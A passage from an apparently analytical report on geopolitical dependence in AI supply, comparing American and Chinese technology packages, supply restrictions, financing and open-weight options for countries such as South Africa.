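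Some American commentators see lock-in as an advantage. GovCIO Media's *How International Partners Might Drive US AI Development*, an opinion article, argues that once a country has built its data centres on American cloud technology, trained its models on American chips and adopted American standards, it will find it much harder to turn to China. Thibaut describes nearly the same effect with Chinese technology, but as a warning. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a gentler view. It recommends building safeguards such as transparency and accountability into the infrastructure that American companies supply, so that buyers receive the rules with the equipment. Buyers may well prefer those rules to China's, but they would have as little say in writing them.

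A complete package can also squeeze out local companies. Omaar (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit Is An Opportunity to Clarify the Role*, noted that foreign governments did not know whether the American package would have a place for their own chips, models and applications. For South Africa, the answer would determine whether Lelapa AI's language models could run alongside an American system or would have to compete with it.

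The US government has also shown that it will restrict supply, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026 and with its chip rule in November. Private companies can cut off customers too. In July 2025 Microsoft blocked email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. Nayara had broken no Indian law, so its executives had little reason to expect a European decision to lock them out of their email.

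China has usually offered more money up front. Thibaut cites an American government audit that found $679 billion of Chinese finance for infrastructure abroad between 2013 and 2021, compared with $76 billion from the United States in the same sectors. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration had since dismantled many of the programmes that supported American technology in developing countries. Carnegie advised Washington to concentrate on cloud services and models in a few large markets, such as Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya. American companies do invest heavily. Host countries take on no debt for the data centres these companies build, but the companies own them.

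The Gulf states offer a partial alternative. The Middle East Institute describes Saudi Arabia and the UAE as possible suppliers of AI computing to Asia and Africa under a US-aligned model. A South African company that rented computing power from Abu Dhabi would have another supplier to bargain with, but the chips would still be mostly American, and Washington could restrict them.

The American and Chinese offers create dependence in different places. Customers depend more on American companies for chips, because few can get performance equal to Nvidia's elsewhere. The leading American models are also closed, so a customer that loses access has no copy to fall back on. African telecoms networks depend more on Chinese companies, and the public finances of some poorer countries depend more on Chinese state lenders. Chinese models leave customers less dependent, but so do Gemma and other American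 open-weight models.

South Africa could limit its dependence by buying the layers separately. A ministry might run an open-weight model, Chinese or American, in a South African company's data centre and keep its records in a database that works on any cloud. It could test a second model every year on the same questions, which would take little more than two weeks of a nurse's time. The data centre's chips would probably still come from Nvidia, and the ministry would need its own engineers to make the parts work together. A single supplier would do that work, which is a major reason governments short of engineers buy the whole package.
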